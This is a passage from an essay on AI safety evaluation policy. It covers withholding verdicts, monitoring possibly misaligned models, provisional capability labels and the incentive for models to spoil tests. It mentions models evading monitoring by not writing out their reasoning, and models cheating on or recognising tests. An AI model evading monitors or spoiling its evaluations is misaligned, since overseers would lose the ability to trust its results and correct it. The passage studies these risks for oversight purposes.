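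As a precaution, a company can also treat a model as though it might be misaligned, by limiting its permissions and monitoring its work. OpenAI did some of this with Astra, and METR recommended that Anthropic monitor close to 100% of its Claude Code activity instead of 10%. METR's preliminary results suggested that recent models can sometimes evade monitoring when they don't write out their reasoning. But monitoring still reduces the harm a misaligned model could do, whereas a company that just releases the model on doubtful evidence accepts the risk without reducing it.

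### Objections to withholding

Withholding a verdict could shield a developer from bad news. An evaluator could blame a faulty test whenever a result was embarrassing, and a developer could describe a model as "under assessment" indefinitely. Treating passes and failures differently partly solves this problem. An uninformative run can cancel an all-clear but not a verified failure in another run, so the evaluator must still publish the failure.

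Control over publication is harder to deal with. Anthropic could have vetoed METR's entire review. According to METR, Anthropic's publication review changed only the wording of one minor point, and METR was free to disclose throughout that a review was under way. If the review had never appeared, outsiders could therefore have asked why. METR wants future agreements to let developers remove sensitive information but not block a whole review.

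Provisional labels can also be confusing. A commenter on *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* was unsure how a model that had reached ASL-3 differed from one that Anthropic was treating as if it had. The protections are the same, but the second label leaves open whether the model has reached ASL-3. Anthropic's announcement gave no date for settling that question, whereas OpenAI replaced "cannot rule out" with a definite finding in 25 days. A provisional label should have an expiry date, after which the developer must either present new evidence or keep the restrictions. Palia and colleagues add that the record should name the person who accepted the remaining uncertainty.

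Withholding a verdict could also reward models that spoil their tests. If a model that cheats or recognises a test gets no verdict, and the developer then releases it on the same terms as a model that passed, training may favour spoiling tests over failing them. The default action when there is no verdict therefore has to be less favourable to the model than the action after an informative pass. The coding agent, for example, might work unattended after a pass but need human approval for each change to security settings after an uninformative test.

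Spoiling a test may also be evidence of misalignment. Suppose 60% of misaligned models would spoil a test and 30% of aligned ones would. If a model starts with a 10% chance of being misaligned, a spoiled test raises that chance to 18%. If both kinds would spoil the test equally often, it stays at 10%. Deliberately breaking the rules of a test is more worrying than recognising one, which is probably weak evidence of misalignment because more capable models do it more often whatever their goals.

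Developers should not penalise models for mentioning that they suspect a test. A model could avoid the penalty by not mentioning its suspicion, and evaluators would lose one of their few ways to notice that a run was uninformative. Anthropic's published principles for Claude describe flagging a suspected test as "fine and good", as long as the model behaves as if the consequences may be real.

Withholding can also delay useful systems. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced Astra's release on 3 September, less than four weeks after the company said it could not rule out Critical capability. The missing verdict caused only part of the delay, since OpenAI had also paused some training for two weeks because of the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI also warned that Astra's safeguards might interrupt legitimate work, including work to defend computer systems. Attackers may then exploit flaws that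 the defenders would otherwise have found.

This is a good reason to measure the loss from abstaining and keep it low. In the earlier example, withholding had a loss of 4, so a 9.1% chance of a serious problem was too high for an all-clear. If delays and restrictions raised that loss to 12, the all-clear would be the better choice even after the insensitive test. An evaluator who ignores the loss from delay will therefore withhold too often. However, a company can sometimes release a system while the verdict is withheld. Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent both reached users while the question about their capabilities was still open, because the companies had safeguards ready.
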